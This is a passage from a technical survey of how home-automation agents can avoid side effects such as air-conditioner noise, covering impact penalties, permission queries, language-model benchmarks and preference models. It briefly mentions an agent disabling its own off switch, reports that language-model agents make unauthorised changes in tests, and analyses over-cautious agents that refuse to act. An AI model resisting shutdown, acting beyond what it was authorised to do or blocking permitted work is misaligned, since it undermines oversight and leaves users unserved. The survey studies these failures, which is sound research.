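|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vase | Never | 0 | 1 |
| Cooler room | 60 minutes | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Noise of the air conditioner | 1 minute | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Noise of the fan | 1 minute | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The noise adds little to the penalty because the agent can end it by switching the machine off. If γ is exactly 1, the measure penalises only irreversible changes, so the noise is not penalised at all.

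The cooling that the user asked for has a penalty 45 times as large as the penalty for noise. Krakovna and colleagues expect the task reward to outweigh the penalty for effects that the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. That works for the omelette, but if a designer raised the penalty weight β enough for noise to affect the agent's choices, the agent would already have stopped cooling the room. The designer would have to explicitly exempt temperature from the comparison.

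Even then, the fan at 35 decibels would get the same penalty as the air conditioner at 50, and the penalty would not depend on how lightly the user sleeps. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could work, but a large weight on quiet states amounts to a stored preference for quiet, and the method was supposed to work without that information.

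Lost sleep is an irreversible consequence of noise, because a user who lies awake until three cannot get those hours back. An agent whose states included the user's sleep would penalize a loud machine much more heavily, but it would need to know that noise keeps people awake.

Relative reachability suits lasting damage better. An agent asked to save energy might consider switching off the freezer. If its model includes the food, the measure will count the spoiled food as a large loss, even though no preference table mentions it. Computing the measure exactly is feasible only in worlds as simple as the test grids, because it requires the reachability between all pairs of states.

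### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

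R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the task and λ plays the same role as β.

The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the user wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough for an agent to avoid irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner in a test. They explain that one action often affects many goals, so an agent that protects arbitrary goals also tends to protect the one the user did not list.

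The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch, which would let it pursue nearly every goal better. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent may also avoid making changes that people would welcome.

In the bedroom example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is quiet, with a reward of 1 for every quiet minute. With γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments, doing nothing in a quiet room is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent starts the air conditioner, the best way to pursue quiet is to switch it off a minute later, which is worth 249. The scaled penalty is 1/250 = 0.004. With the default λ of 0.67, this reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.003 on a task worth 1. The penalty is small even though the auxiliary goal exactly matches the user's preference, because the method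 measures whether quiet is still attainable, not whether the room is quiet.

The related proposal *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* has the same weakness here. It rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks, and an agent that turns on a noisy air conditioner can still make the room quiet later by pressing a button. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object more generally to this family of methods. They argue that an agent has to consider effects on others explicitly, because it may harm other people even while preserving its own abilities. For example, noise can bother the people in a room without making a home agent any worse at its work.

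*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a newer version of the method that no longer focuses on ability. It allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values, so a designer could score each action by the decibels it adds. It also adjusts λ as the agent works, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. In a home, the agent could grow more cautious after complaints and less cautious after weeks without any. The guarantee covers the average over many nights, so a bad outcome is still possible on any one night.

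### Learning the penalty from feedback

An agent can also start with no penalty and learn one from the people it disturbs. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed this for agents with incomplete models in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and extended it in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). They define negative side effects as undesirable effects that the agent's model leaves out. Their method covers side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, always follow from certain actions, and appear immediately. Air conditioner noise meets all three conditions.

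The agent collects feedback on its actions, fits a statistical model to predict the penalty in new situations, and then plans again. When planning, it gives the task strict priority, with some slack.

An algorithm can estimate how much slack the agent needs. It finds the best plan for the task, disables every action that has a side effect, and finds the best plan that remains. The slack is the difference in value:

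δ = |V(best plan) − V(best plan without side effects)|.

If no plan remains, the algorithm reports that the agent cannot do the task without side effects.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated domains, each with five 15 × 15 grids:

| Domain | Task | Mild side effect (penalty 5) | Severe side effect (penalty 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | Push a box to a goal as fast as possible | Pushing it over one type of surface | Pushing it over a more sensitive surface |
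| Driving | Reach a goal at the lowest cost, where a fast move costs 1 and a slow one 2 | Driving fast through a puddle | Splashing a pedestrian |

With 500 samples, asking a person for the exact penalty of random actions greatly reduced side effects, as did asking them to approve or reject random actions. Having a person correct the agent's behaviour as it worked needed few samples but constant supervision. Demonstrations of the whole task were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about situations the demonstrator never entered. When a plan without side effects existed, it typically required slack of no more than 15% of the task's cost.

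This approach can handle a side effect that is missing from the agent's ontology. If a user rejects "air conditioner on high" every night, the agent can learn to avoid that setting without having an entry for noise. However, it would not learn that running the vacuum cleaner at night is also a bad idea, because it has no property that links the two machines.

The agent still needs the features that distinguish harmful actions from acceptable ones. When the researchers removed the surface type from the box-pushing agent's description of the world, the agent could no longer tell where pushing was harmful, and it performed worse. Similarly, a home agent that doesn't record whether anyone is asleep would struggle to tell when the air conditioner bothers a user who complains about it at midnight but welcomes it at noon.

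An agent can also infer too much from a correction. When a user corrects Saisubramanian and colleagues' agent, it treats every action except the one the user chose as unacceptable in that situation. If the user switches from the air conditioner on high to the fan, the agent would conclude that quiet mode is unacceptable too.

The slack estimate can be too large in the four-option bedroom. All three ways of cooling the room add noise. Disabling them leaves only doing nothing, which keeps the room 6 °C above the ideal, so the slack is 6 °C. An agent with that much slack will always do nothing, although cooling is nominally its first priority. If the user objects only to noise above 40 decibels, quiet mode remains available, so the slack is 2 °C and the agent chooses quiet mode. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can use up a lot of slack for a small reduction in side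 effects, and they let the user override the estimate.

When no plan avoids the side effect, a person may be able to change the surroundings. In a second set of box-pushing tests, the researchers supplied 24 modifications, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving the vase to a corner. After seeing at most five examples of the agent's route, a simulated helper could choose a modification that prevented the side effects without changing the route. In a bedroom, someone could move the bed away from the air conditioner or fit a mount that absorbs vibration.

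### Which side effects people tolerate

How cautious an agent should be about side effects depends partly on how many people object to them. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports a study in which 76.66% of participants were willing to tolerate a household robot's side effect, and 87.77% were willing to tolerate the milder side effects of a self-driving car. Participants generally accepted side effects that were neither severe nor relevant to safety, but they preferred to reduce them as far as possible.

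Many were also willing to help avoid side effects. In the robot case, 74.45% would put a protective sheet on the surface, and in the car case, 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite another 2021 publication, by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, for the finding that users will generally make minor changes like these.

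The respondents were answering about imagined machines, and someone who accepts a side effect in a questionnaire may feel differently after living with it for a week. Taken at face value, their answers count against both avoiding every side effect like the robot's, which about three quarters of users accept, and never checking, which would annoy the rest.

### Permission for each feature

When users differ this much, the agent can ask them. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, each of them free, locked or unknown. The agent may change free features, must not change locked ones, and doesn't know whether the user minds changes to unknown ones. Until it has permission, it looks for the best plan that changes only free features. In the bedroom, the request makes temperature a free feature, an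 exemption that impact penalties lack.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the agent first discards the irrelevant ones, which the best plan would not change under any combination of answers. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch by crossing a carpet, moving one of two boxes, or taking a longer way round. A third box is irrelevant because no optimal plan moves it.

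If the agent may ask about only k features, it chooses them by minimax regret, comparing each set of questions with the best alternative set.

Suppose the bedroom agent can ask about only one feature, and the designer has divided noise into two features, "up to 40 decibels" and "above 40". The agent needs permission for the lower band to use quiet mode, for both bands to run the air conditioner on high, and for the lower band and a draught to run the fan. It should ask about the lower band, because a yes allows quiet mode, which is 4 °C cooler than doing nothing. A yes to the upper band alone would allow nothing new, so asking about that band instead could leave the room 4 °C warmer. If noise were a single feature, a yes would also permit 50 decibels all night.

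Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids, each with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. The method always found a question set with the smallest possible worst-case loss, and it was much faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler method that adds features greedily was largest when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant features.

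They also describe "revertible" features, which the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end of the task. Noise fits this category well, since a user who says the bedroom must be quiet again by eleven has permitted the agent to make noise cooling it before then.

The method assumes that the agent knows which features its actions change and is unsure only about the user's wishes. If the agent doesn't know that the air conditioner is loud, it will never ask about noise. Questions also interrupt people. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, studies how an agent can ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

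### Side effects of language-model agents

The work on grid worlds assumes an agent that plans using an explicit model. Recent tests of language-model agents, which have no such model, check for actions the user did not authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains a trap, such as an ambiguous instruction or a chance to do more than the user asked. Software then checks the record of the agent's actions for task success and for unauthorised changes, such as a message to the wrong recipient.

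Eleven leading models each attempted every task, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised side effect. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous tasks and averaged 8.4% for the others. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change, which a test that measured only success would have missed.

SABench would still pass an agent that started a loud air conditioner, because it checks the agent's commands, not their effects on the room. The main test of IoTGPT has the same limitation.

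The labels that developers attach to software tools have a similar gap. The Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Starting an air conditioner isn't read-only, but few developers would call it destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also notes that the protocol treats these labels as advisory.

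The same paper gives a reason not to rely on a model to ask for permission unprompted. Its researchers trained several versions of small agents and gave them tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None learned to ask. The paper cites earlier work that attributes such guessing to training that rewards language models for filling in missing values. A designer who wants certain effects to require permission would do better to enforce this with ordinary software that holds back a command until the user agrees.

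### When caution leaves the room too hot

An agent that avoids every unapproved side effect can become useless. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. That made the scaled penalty 1 and the net reward 1 − λ, which is negative. A permission rule can have the same result. If the user has not allowed changes in noise, the agent cannot cool the bedroom, because every way of cooling it changes the noise level.

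One argument for caution is that a user left too hot at night will notice and can correct the problem with one sentence, while a side effect may go unnoticed until the damage is done. This is a good argument when the side effect involves locked doors, freezers or pets, but a weak one for noise, which the user hears at once and can stop just as easily.

The reply also treats inaction as harmless. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, however hot the room becomes. For a frail person on a 32 °C night, doing nothing could be the most dangerous option.

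A designer can therefore strictly require the user's permission only for effects that are hard to undo or that the user might not notice, such as unlocking a door or switching off a freezer. For effects like noise from cooling, the agent can act within a limit, learn from complaints and weigh the noise against the benefit of the cooling. To tell these effects apart, the agent needs to know how long each one lasts and whether the user will notice it.

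## Letting a language model judge the trade-off

Device ontologies such as EUPont leave out knowledge that an agent needs to judge how long an effect lasts and whether the user will notice it. A large language model already has much of this knowledge. For example, a current model can explain that an air conditioner's compressor hums, that the hum stops when the machine does, and that opening a window instead may let in street noise. A designer could therefore skip the effect records and penalties and let the model decide.

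### The case for trusting the model

A language model can use information that doesn't fit the properties in a preference table. IoTGPT cannot store a dislike of draughts, but a model given the comment "the fan gave me a stiff neck" can choose another device.

Models can also infer context. If a user says "I have an early flight, can you cool the bedroom?", a model can work out that the user is about to sleep and would probably like a quiet setting, even though the request mentions neither sleep nor noise. It can also propose a plan that nobody programmed. In the bedroom example, cooling the room before bedtime was often the best option, but someone had to think of it and add it to the list of options.

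Zhan, Li and colleagues (*HearthNet*, 2026) demonstrated this kind of flexibility with a group of language-model agents that run real devices. A user wrote "I'm working from home today", and the system had no rule for this. The agents set the lights below 60% brightness, lowered the speaker below 30% volume and turned off the television. They completed the task in four of five runs, with a median time of 8 seconds.

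Language models have also controlled cooling in real buildings. The 2026 review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* lists a trial with 30 office workers in which a language model used sensor data and the occupants' feedback. The model cut energy use by 47.9% and raised comfort by 26.4%. These figures don't include noise. Many of the other systems in the review have run only in simulation.

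### Sensitivity to the prompt

The same model can make different choices when the text it is given changes. *ThermoLLM* (2026) found that language-model controllers were competitive with standard ones at balancing comfort and energy use, but depended heavily on the quality and structure of the context they received.

A simple puzzle shows how large the effect can be. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the question is whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with each of six prompts:

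| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model | 0% |
| Facts about the user, including the car's model and where it was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The instruction and the facts | 95% |
| Everything above | 100% |

Making the model state the goal before answering helped much more than giving it facts. If this carries over to homes, adding "the user likes quiet" to a prompt may help less than requiring the model to list how each device would affect the room.

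However, the benefit can disappear in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same instruction produced the right answer in 100 of 100 trials when used alone, but in 0 of 20 trials inside one longer prompt of the kind used in products and 6 of 20 inside another. Prompts for home agents are also long because they contain device lists, command formats and rules.

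### Knowing about an effect without using it

The models that recommended walking to the car wash had surely learned that a car wash needs a car. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this failure salience bias, in which the stated distance outweighs the unstated requirement. The request "Help me cool off" has the same structure, since it mentions temperature but not noise. IoTGPT defaulted to cooling even though it contained a capable model.

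*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined how seven models weigh distance against the need for a car. It measured how strongly each model favoured walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop as the distance varied. Each model's curves for the two destinations had nearly the same shape, but the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore treated the need for a car as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. Six of the seven answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly across three such puzzles.

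This way of combining reasons is acceptable for ordinary noise, because a weighted sum also lets enough cooling outweigh some noise, but it is wrong for a hard limit. If the user has ruled out anything above 40 decibels at night, the model should not choose 50 decibels, even if the room is very hot.

Two larger tests compare recognising a physical hazard with avoiding it. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, first gave nine models 1,000 household actions, each with a description of the surroundings, and asked whether the action was safe. Gemini-3-pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones, such as running a microwave with metal inside. The models then planned 243 longer tasks, such as making breakfast, in homes with about 12 potential hazards each. A simulator executed the plans and checked them for hazards during and after the task. Gemini-3-pro's results depended heavily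 on the prompt:

| Planning prompt | Plans without hazards | Plans that also completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example plans | 37.45% | 35.80% |
| Ordinary examples and written safety guidelines | 70.37% | 67.49% |
| Examples of avoiding hazards | 59.67% | 58.02% |
| Examples of avoiding hazards and guidelines | 79.42% | 76.13% |
| The same, with a review of the plan before execution | 84.77% | 78.19% |

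The 12 chances to fail in a plan with 12 hazards don't explain Gemini's drop. If it had avoided each hazard with the 99.2% reliability it showed on single actions, about 91% of its plans would have been free of hazards (0.992¹² ≈ 0.91). With ordinary examples, 37% were. For Qwen3-32B, which identified 91.8% of unsafe actions, the same rough calculation predicts 36% hazard-free plans. Farag and colleagues measured 28%, so most of that model's shortfall could come from the number of hazards.

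The single-action prompt also included a general reminder about safety, which the basic planning prompt lacked, so the reminder may explain some of the gap. This is still relevant to a home agent, because users who ask for a cooler room seldom add a reminder to consider noise.

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap even with a prompt that included an example of dealing with a hazard. They tested eleven models in simulated kitchens. In one test, the model only had to judge a scene and report any hazard. In the other, it carried out a chore and had to remove the hazard before continuing, for example by taking a phone out of the sink before washing a knife. With a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards when judging scenes but dealt with only 60.1% during chores. The researchers ran this model on just 100 examples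 because of the cost.

Most of the wrong actions during chores were steps towards the assigned goal, which suggests that the task took precedence over the hazard. A home agent asked for cooling could neglect noise in the same way.

Neither test includes noise or a user's preference for quiet, and newer models have since surpassed those tested. A model could also miss a nuisance more easily than a fire hazard, because running an air conditioner is normally the right response to a hot room.

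### The user's trade-off rate

A model that identifies the noise as a side effect still has to estimate how much it matters to this user. General knowledge can provide typical values, such as the averages from the two office experiments. But users might differ on whether a cooler room on a warm night is worth the noise of the machine.

How much a wrong guess hurts the user depends on the available options. In the bedroom example, quiet mode was never far from the best, so a model that tends to compromise would do well there without information about the user's rate. If the only choices were the air conditioner on high and no cooling, a wrong guess could leave the user worse off by the equivalent of 4 to 6 °C.

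Designers can state a priority in the prompt. In one temperature-control prompt from *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), minimal use of the fan is the first priority and matching the target temperature is the second. This ranking doesn't specify how warm the room may get before the fan should run.

### What SMH-Bench measures

*SMH-Bench* (2026) is one of the broadest tests of language-model agents in the home. Its 1,100 tasks cover seven kinds of work: single commands, commands for several devices, vague requests, scheduled automations, conversations over several turns, remembered preferences, and questions about the home. The simulated homes range from small apartments to one with 135 devices.

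Thirteen models did the tasks in two ways. In the direct setting, the model received a full description of the home and gave one answer. In the interactive setting, it started with lists of rooms and devices, then used tools to look up details and issue commands. The table gives success rates for five of the models:

| Model | Direct, all tasks | Interactive, all tasks | Interactive, vague requests | Interactive, remembered preferences |
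|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.5% | 85.2% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 76.7% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 84.7% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 86.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9% | 56.5% | 72.0% | 57.0% |

Scheduled automations were a common weakness, with no model exceeding 70.7% on them in either setting. Larger homes were also harder: Gemini-3.1-Pro's interactive score fell from 90.2% in the simple homes to 78.6% in the complex one.

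Both prompts tell the model to act when the context leaves only one reasonable device, function and setting, and otherwise to ask. In one example, a user complains that the living room is a little hot. The model should reply that the room has both a fan and an air conditioner, and ask which one to adjust. This gives the user a chance to avoid the louder machine, but the example question doesn't mention noise. If the room had only an air conditioner, the request would have one reading, so the model should turn it on without asking. The rule therefore covers requests whose meaning is uncertain, but not clear requests that would harm another preference.

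Models broke the rule both by asking for clarification when they should have acted and by acting when they should have asked. In the direct setting, GPT-5.4 made the first error 60 times and the second 25 times, while Claude-Sonnet-4.6 made the first 14 times and the second 46 times.

No SMH-Bench task scores a physical side effect. For most commands, software compares the final device states with the expected ones and requires all other devices to stay unchanged. Under this rule, an agent fails if it switches off the wrong lamp, but it would also fail if it paused the television to make up for the air conditioner's noise. The sensor readings listed for the simulator include temperature and humidity but not room noise.

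The scoring could even discourage a useful question. GPT-5 judges whether each request for clarification is reasonable. Under its instructions, a question fails if it introduces unnecessary assumptions or "dimensions", or if the user's request is already clear. "The air conditioner is loud; do you still want it?" might fail on both grounds. The judge receives the request, a summary of the home and the conversation so far, but has no separate field for the user's stored preferences, so the fact that this user likes quiet might be missing from its input.

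### Noise and side effects in other tests

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) treats device noise as a clue to what the user means rather than as a side effect. Its 1,360 synthetic and 272 recorded episodes combine speech with images and surrounding sound. When a user says "Silence that humming noise", for example, the model has to find the humming device. The researchers scored 16 models on whether they picked the right device and achieved the requested result. The synthetic episodes already place device sounds inside a three-dimensional model of a home, so researchers could extend the test to measure how loud a room becomes after each command.

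*HomeFlow* (2026) uses 1,678 tasks of five types, including vague requests and remembered preferences, but none of the types concerns side effects. *AdaHome* (2026) explicitly allows reasonable extra actions. If a user says the living room is dusty, an agent may start an air purifier as well as the robot vacuum without losing marks. This rule avoids penalizing useful extra actions, though both machines add noise.

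A rubric in *AdaPlanBench* (2026) rates household plans on "consequence awareness", from 1 for plans that overlook important side effects to 5 for plans that anticipate them and reduce the harm. A language model using this rubric could mark down an agent for running a loud machine beside a sleeping person. To judge a milder conflict, it would also need the user's preferences.

Some tests deliberately focus on the main outcome. The scoring guide in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) puts an answer in the lowest band if it names a secondary effect but misses the primary one. That is fair for a question about the most immediate consequence, but a good score on such a test is little evidence that a model will notice side effects.

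### Arbitration between specialised agents

A designer can also divide the decision among several agents. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, use seven language-model agents for different areas of the home. Each has a fixed priority: safety 1.0, health 0.9, security 0.8, privacy 0.7, energy 0.6, climate 0.5 and maintenance 0.4. Every 20 seconds, the agents read the same device data and may issue commands. When they send competing commands to one device, the system tries four methods in order:

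1. If the safety agent sent one of the commands, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses, using the commands, the device data, the resident's settings and the priorities.
3. If the model fails to produce a decision, the system compares scores based on past performance and priority.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the highest priority wins.

The score in the third step is

0.6 · acceptance · (1 − 0.5 · conflict rate) + 0.4 · priority.

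Acceptance is the share of the agent's past decisions that the system accepted, and the conflict rate is how often its decisions conflicted with others. Acceptance was 99% to 100% in the tests. If both agents have 100% acceptance, the climate agent beats the energy agent only if its conflict rate is at least about 13 percentage points lower. The formula includes neither the loudness of a machine nor the user's ranking.

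The order makes sense for emergencies, since an energy-saving agent shouldn't overrule the response to a gas leak. It works less well for a user who ranks quiet above cooling, because no agent represents quiet. Residents can set quiet hours, which the system includes in the agents' prompts, so the climate agent may take them into account. If it starts the air conditioner anyway, no other agent is responsible for issuing a competing command, and arbitration doesn't begin without one.

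The energy agent might object to running the air conditioner because it uses electricity. Under fixed priorities, energy would beat climate and the room would stay quiet, but only by accident. A resident can change the balance with a slider between comfort and energy. Moving it fully towards comfort raises climate's priority to 0.6 and lowers energy's to 0.5, which favours the air conditioner. A resident who finds quiet comfortable would therefore make the room noisier by choosing comfort.

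A quiet agent would represent the user's preference, but setting its priority would raise the same problem as in DepSys. Under fixed priority, it would always beat the climate agent if its priority were above 0.5 and always lose if it were below, however hot the room was. The language model in the second step could take both the temperature and the user's ranking into account. That step is the best place in this design to resolve the conflict, provided the prompt includes the ranking and the model uses it.

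Rangila and colleagues report that the system accepted all 3,916 decisions in its final set of simulated sessions. This shows that the decisions passed the system's own checks, but the tests did not measure whether a resident would have liked the results.

### Tracing a decision afterwards

HearthNet handles conflicts by consulting a history of requests, commands and outcomes, which one agent records in Git, a system programmers use to track changes to files. In the demonstration, a scheduled evening routine tried to dim the lights while a work-from-home arrangement was still active. The main agent found two incompatible states for one device, consulted the history, and kept the lights as they were because it ranked the user's request above the schedule. Zhan and colleagues report that HearthNet detected and resolved all five such conflicts in one test home with about ten devices.

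The log would help a user find out why the air conditioner started at midnight, but HearthNet, like SHACR, would miss the conflict with the preference for quiet. The demonstration also shows a risk in letting a model interpret history. Zhan and colleagues treat the lighting as an explicit user request, but the user had said only "I'm working from home today". The agents chose the brightness, then protected it as if the user had asked for it.

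### Proposing effects with a model and storing the checked ones

A designer can use a model's broad knowledge without relying on it to produce the right fact during every request. When someone installs a device, the model goes through the device's actions and proposes any effects on each environmental property, such as noise. A person, a product label or a sensor test then confirms or rejects each proposal, and the agent stores the confirmed effects as structured records. Later, ordinary software retrieves all records for every device that could serve a request, whether or not the user mentioned noise.

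The check matters because models also report effects that aren't there. Gemini-3-pro wrongly labeled 22.7% of CAPSafe's safe actions as unsafe. If 40 of a home's 180 pairs of actions and properties were real effects, the model, at its CAPSafe error rates, would find nearly all 40 but also report about 32 false ones. An agent that relied on the unchecked list might refuse to run harmless devices.

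Results from the hazard tests support telling a model about the relevant effects when it plans. In CAPSafe, written guidelines raised Gemini-3-pro's rate of hazard-free plans from 37% to 70%. GPT-5 had written the guidelines to summarise the benchmark's hazards, so they were unusually well matched to the test. The guidelines did little for the smaller open models. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate, counting only safe plans, rose from 16.05% to 18.52%.

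Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave the model doing the chore a separate judge's findings. Qwen 3 VL 32B's success rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misuse of appliances. Its average across all hazards rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%, and its rate for fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. Supplying the information helps on average, but the designer can't assume that the model will act on it. Similarly, SHACR's graph improved a model's detection of conflicting rules, but the model still missed some.

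Engineers already give language models physical facts rather than relying on the models to recall them. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes a ventilation controller whose prompt lists the main trade-offs, including the fact that fan power grows with the cube of fan speed. Ordinary software also keeps each command within the device's permitted range, though this doesn't guarantee a comfortable room.

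In a home, software could similarly enforce a noise limit after the model chooses an action. If the model proposes running the air conditioner on high and the records show 50 decibels at the bed for that setting, above the limit, the software blocks the command and returns the reason. The model can then suggest quiet mode or cooling the room earlier, and the software checks the new plan against the same records. If a device has no noise record, the agent should test the device or ask the user.

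## How finely preferences must be known

Even if an agent knows that an air conditioner will produce 45 decibels at the bed, it still has to know how much the noise would bother its user. IoTGPT's preference tables don't contain this information, and adding more levels to them would not supply it.

Suppose two users both have the table "temperature: low, noise: low", but one would accept a loud room to be cool and the other would rather be hot. An agent that works only from the table has to treat them alike, so on a hot night it will make the wrong choice for one of them. The agent still can't tell them apart if both replace "low" with the same exact ideals, such as 23 °C and 30 decibels. When no device can deliver both ideals, the agent also needs to know how quickly the room gets worse for each person as it moves away from each ideal.

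Preference granularity is how much detail a stored preference includes. This detail can be a level, a context, a priority, a limit or a trade-off rate. Getting more detail usually takes more questions or more data.

### A bedroom before and after midnight

Suppose a user, Lena, reads in bed until midnight and then tries to sleep. Her ideal is 23 °C and 30 decibels. The bedroom has an air conditioner and a fan, with these invented figures:

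| Option | Felt temperature | Noise | Degrees above ideal | Decibels above ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | 23 °C | 45 dB | 0 | 15 |
| Fan | 25 °C | 36 dB | 2 | 6 |
| Neither | 27 °C | 30 dB | 4 | 0 |

Under a weighted sum with a trade-off rate of w degrees per decibel, the air conditioner is best when w is below 0.22, the fan is best between 0.22 and 0.33, and running neither is best above 0.33. Lena's rate is 0.1 while she reads and 0.3 once she wants to sleep, so the agent should run the air conditioner until midnight and the fan afterwards.

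### Levels and priorities for each context

Separate levels for each context solve Lena's problem when she reads but not when she sleeps. If her table for reading is "temperature: low, noise: medium" and 45 decibels counts as medium, the agent can run the air conditioner all evening. Her table for sleeping has "low" for both properties, so the conflict returns at midnight. Levels are easy to obtain, since an agent can infer them from device logs.

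The agent also has to notice that the context has changed. Lena makes no request at midnight from which IoTGPT could infer the change, so an air conditioner that the agent rightly started at ten could run until morning. To prevent this, the agent would have to recheck the running devices whenever the context might have changed, for example at a set time or when the reading lamp goes off.

A priority order determines which property to protect first. *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* proposes that users arrange their concerns in layers through a simple interface. Someone might put health at the top, comfort and finances together below it, and information at the bottom. Anything the user doesn't rank goes into the lowest layer. The order can differ between contexts. For example, relaxing might come before writing at home but after it at work.

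If Lena ranks temperature first while reading and noise first while sleeping, the agent will run the air conditioner until midnight and then switch everything off. She would have preferred the fan, which strict priority never selects here. The loss is small, because at a rate of 0.3 the fan has a penalty of 3.8 and doing nothing has a penalty of 4, but it would be larger on a hotter night.

Ranking properties takes little effort. Six properties have 720 possible strict orders, but ten well-chosen pairwise comparisons are always enough to find the user's order. Sorting properties into layers takes fewer comparisons, since the user can leave properties within a layer tied. The effort multiplies if every context needs its own ranking.

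### Conditional preferences

A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, stores statements such as "after midnight, I prefer the fan to the air conditioner, other things being equal". It is a graph with a point for each variable and arrows showing which preferences depend on which variables. Each variable has a table with a row for every condition that matters to it. If Lena lives on a quiet street, hers might look like this, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

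| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Before midnight | Air conditioner ≻ fan ≻ neither |
| Device | After midnight | Fan ≻ neither ≻ air conditioner |
| Window | Air conditioner running | Closed ≻ open |
| Window | Air conditioner off | Open ≻ closed |

The agent follows the arrows from the time to the device and from the device to the window. After midnight, it chooses the fan with the window open, which is what Lena wants, without requiring her to assign numbers to her preferences.

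However, these preferences are about devices, so Lena's rows will be out of date if she buys a quieter air conditioner. IoTGPT's property tables avoid this problem.

A CP-net can also use properties, but then it may leave the main conflict open. Suppose Lena states that she prefers cool to warm and quiet to loud, other things being equal. Each statement compares two rooms that differ in one property, which gives two chains:

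```
cool and quiet  ≻  cool and loud   ≻  warm and loud
cool and quiet  ≻  warm and quiet  ≻  warm and loud
```

The agent has to choose between "cool and loud" and "warm and quiet", but the net doesn't rank them because no chain connects them. An extension called a TCP-net adds statements of importance, such as "after midnight, noise matters more than temperature". The agent then has a priority order that depends on the time, which settles the choice but again rules out the fan.

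In a CP-net, a preference that depends on k yes-or-no conditions can need 2ᵏ rows. If Lena's choice of device depends on whether it is after midnight, whether she has a guest, and whether the room is above 30 °C, she may have to fill in eight rows for that one choice.

### Limits and trade-off rates

With a limit, Lena could rule out anything above 40 decibels after midnight. The limit excludes the air conditioner, and the fan is the coolest option left. One number therefore leads to the right choice in this bedroom. Few people know what 40 decibels sounds like, but the agent could run the fan at increasing speeds and ask Lena to say when it gets too loud.

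A limit doesn't rank the options that meet it. Suppose Lena also owns a small desk fan that makes the room feel like 26 °C and raises the noise to only 32 decibels. An agent that takes the coolest permitted option would still choose the larger fan. At Lena's rate of 0.3, the desk fan's penalty is 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6, so she would be slightly happier with it.

A trade-off rate settles all these choices, including those involving devices Lena hasn't bought yet. She needs one rate for reading and another for sleeping. These rates are hard to find out, since people rarely think in degrees per decibel. An agent could start from a typical rate, and several experiments have tried to measure one.

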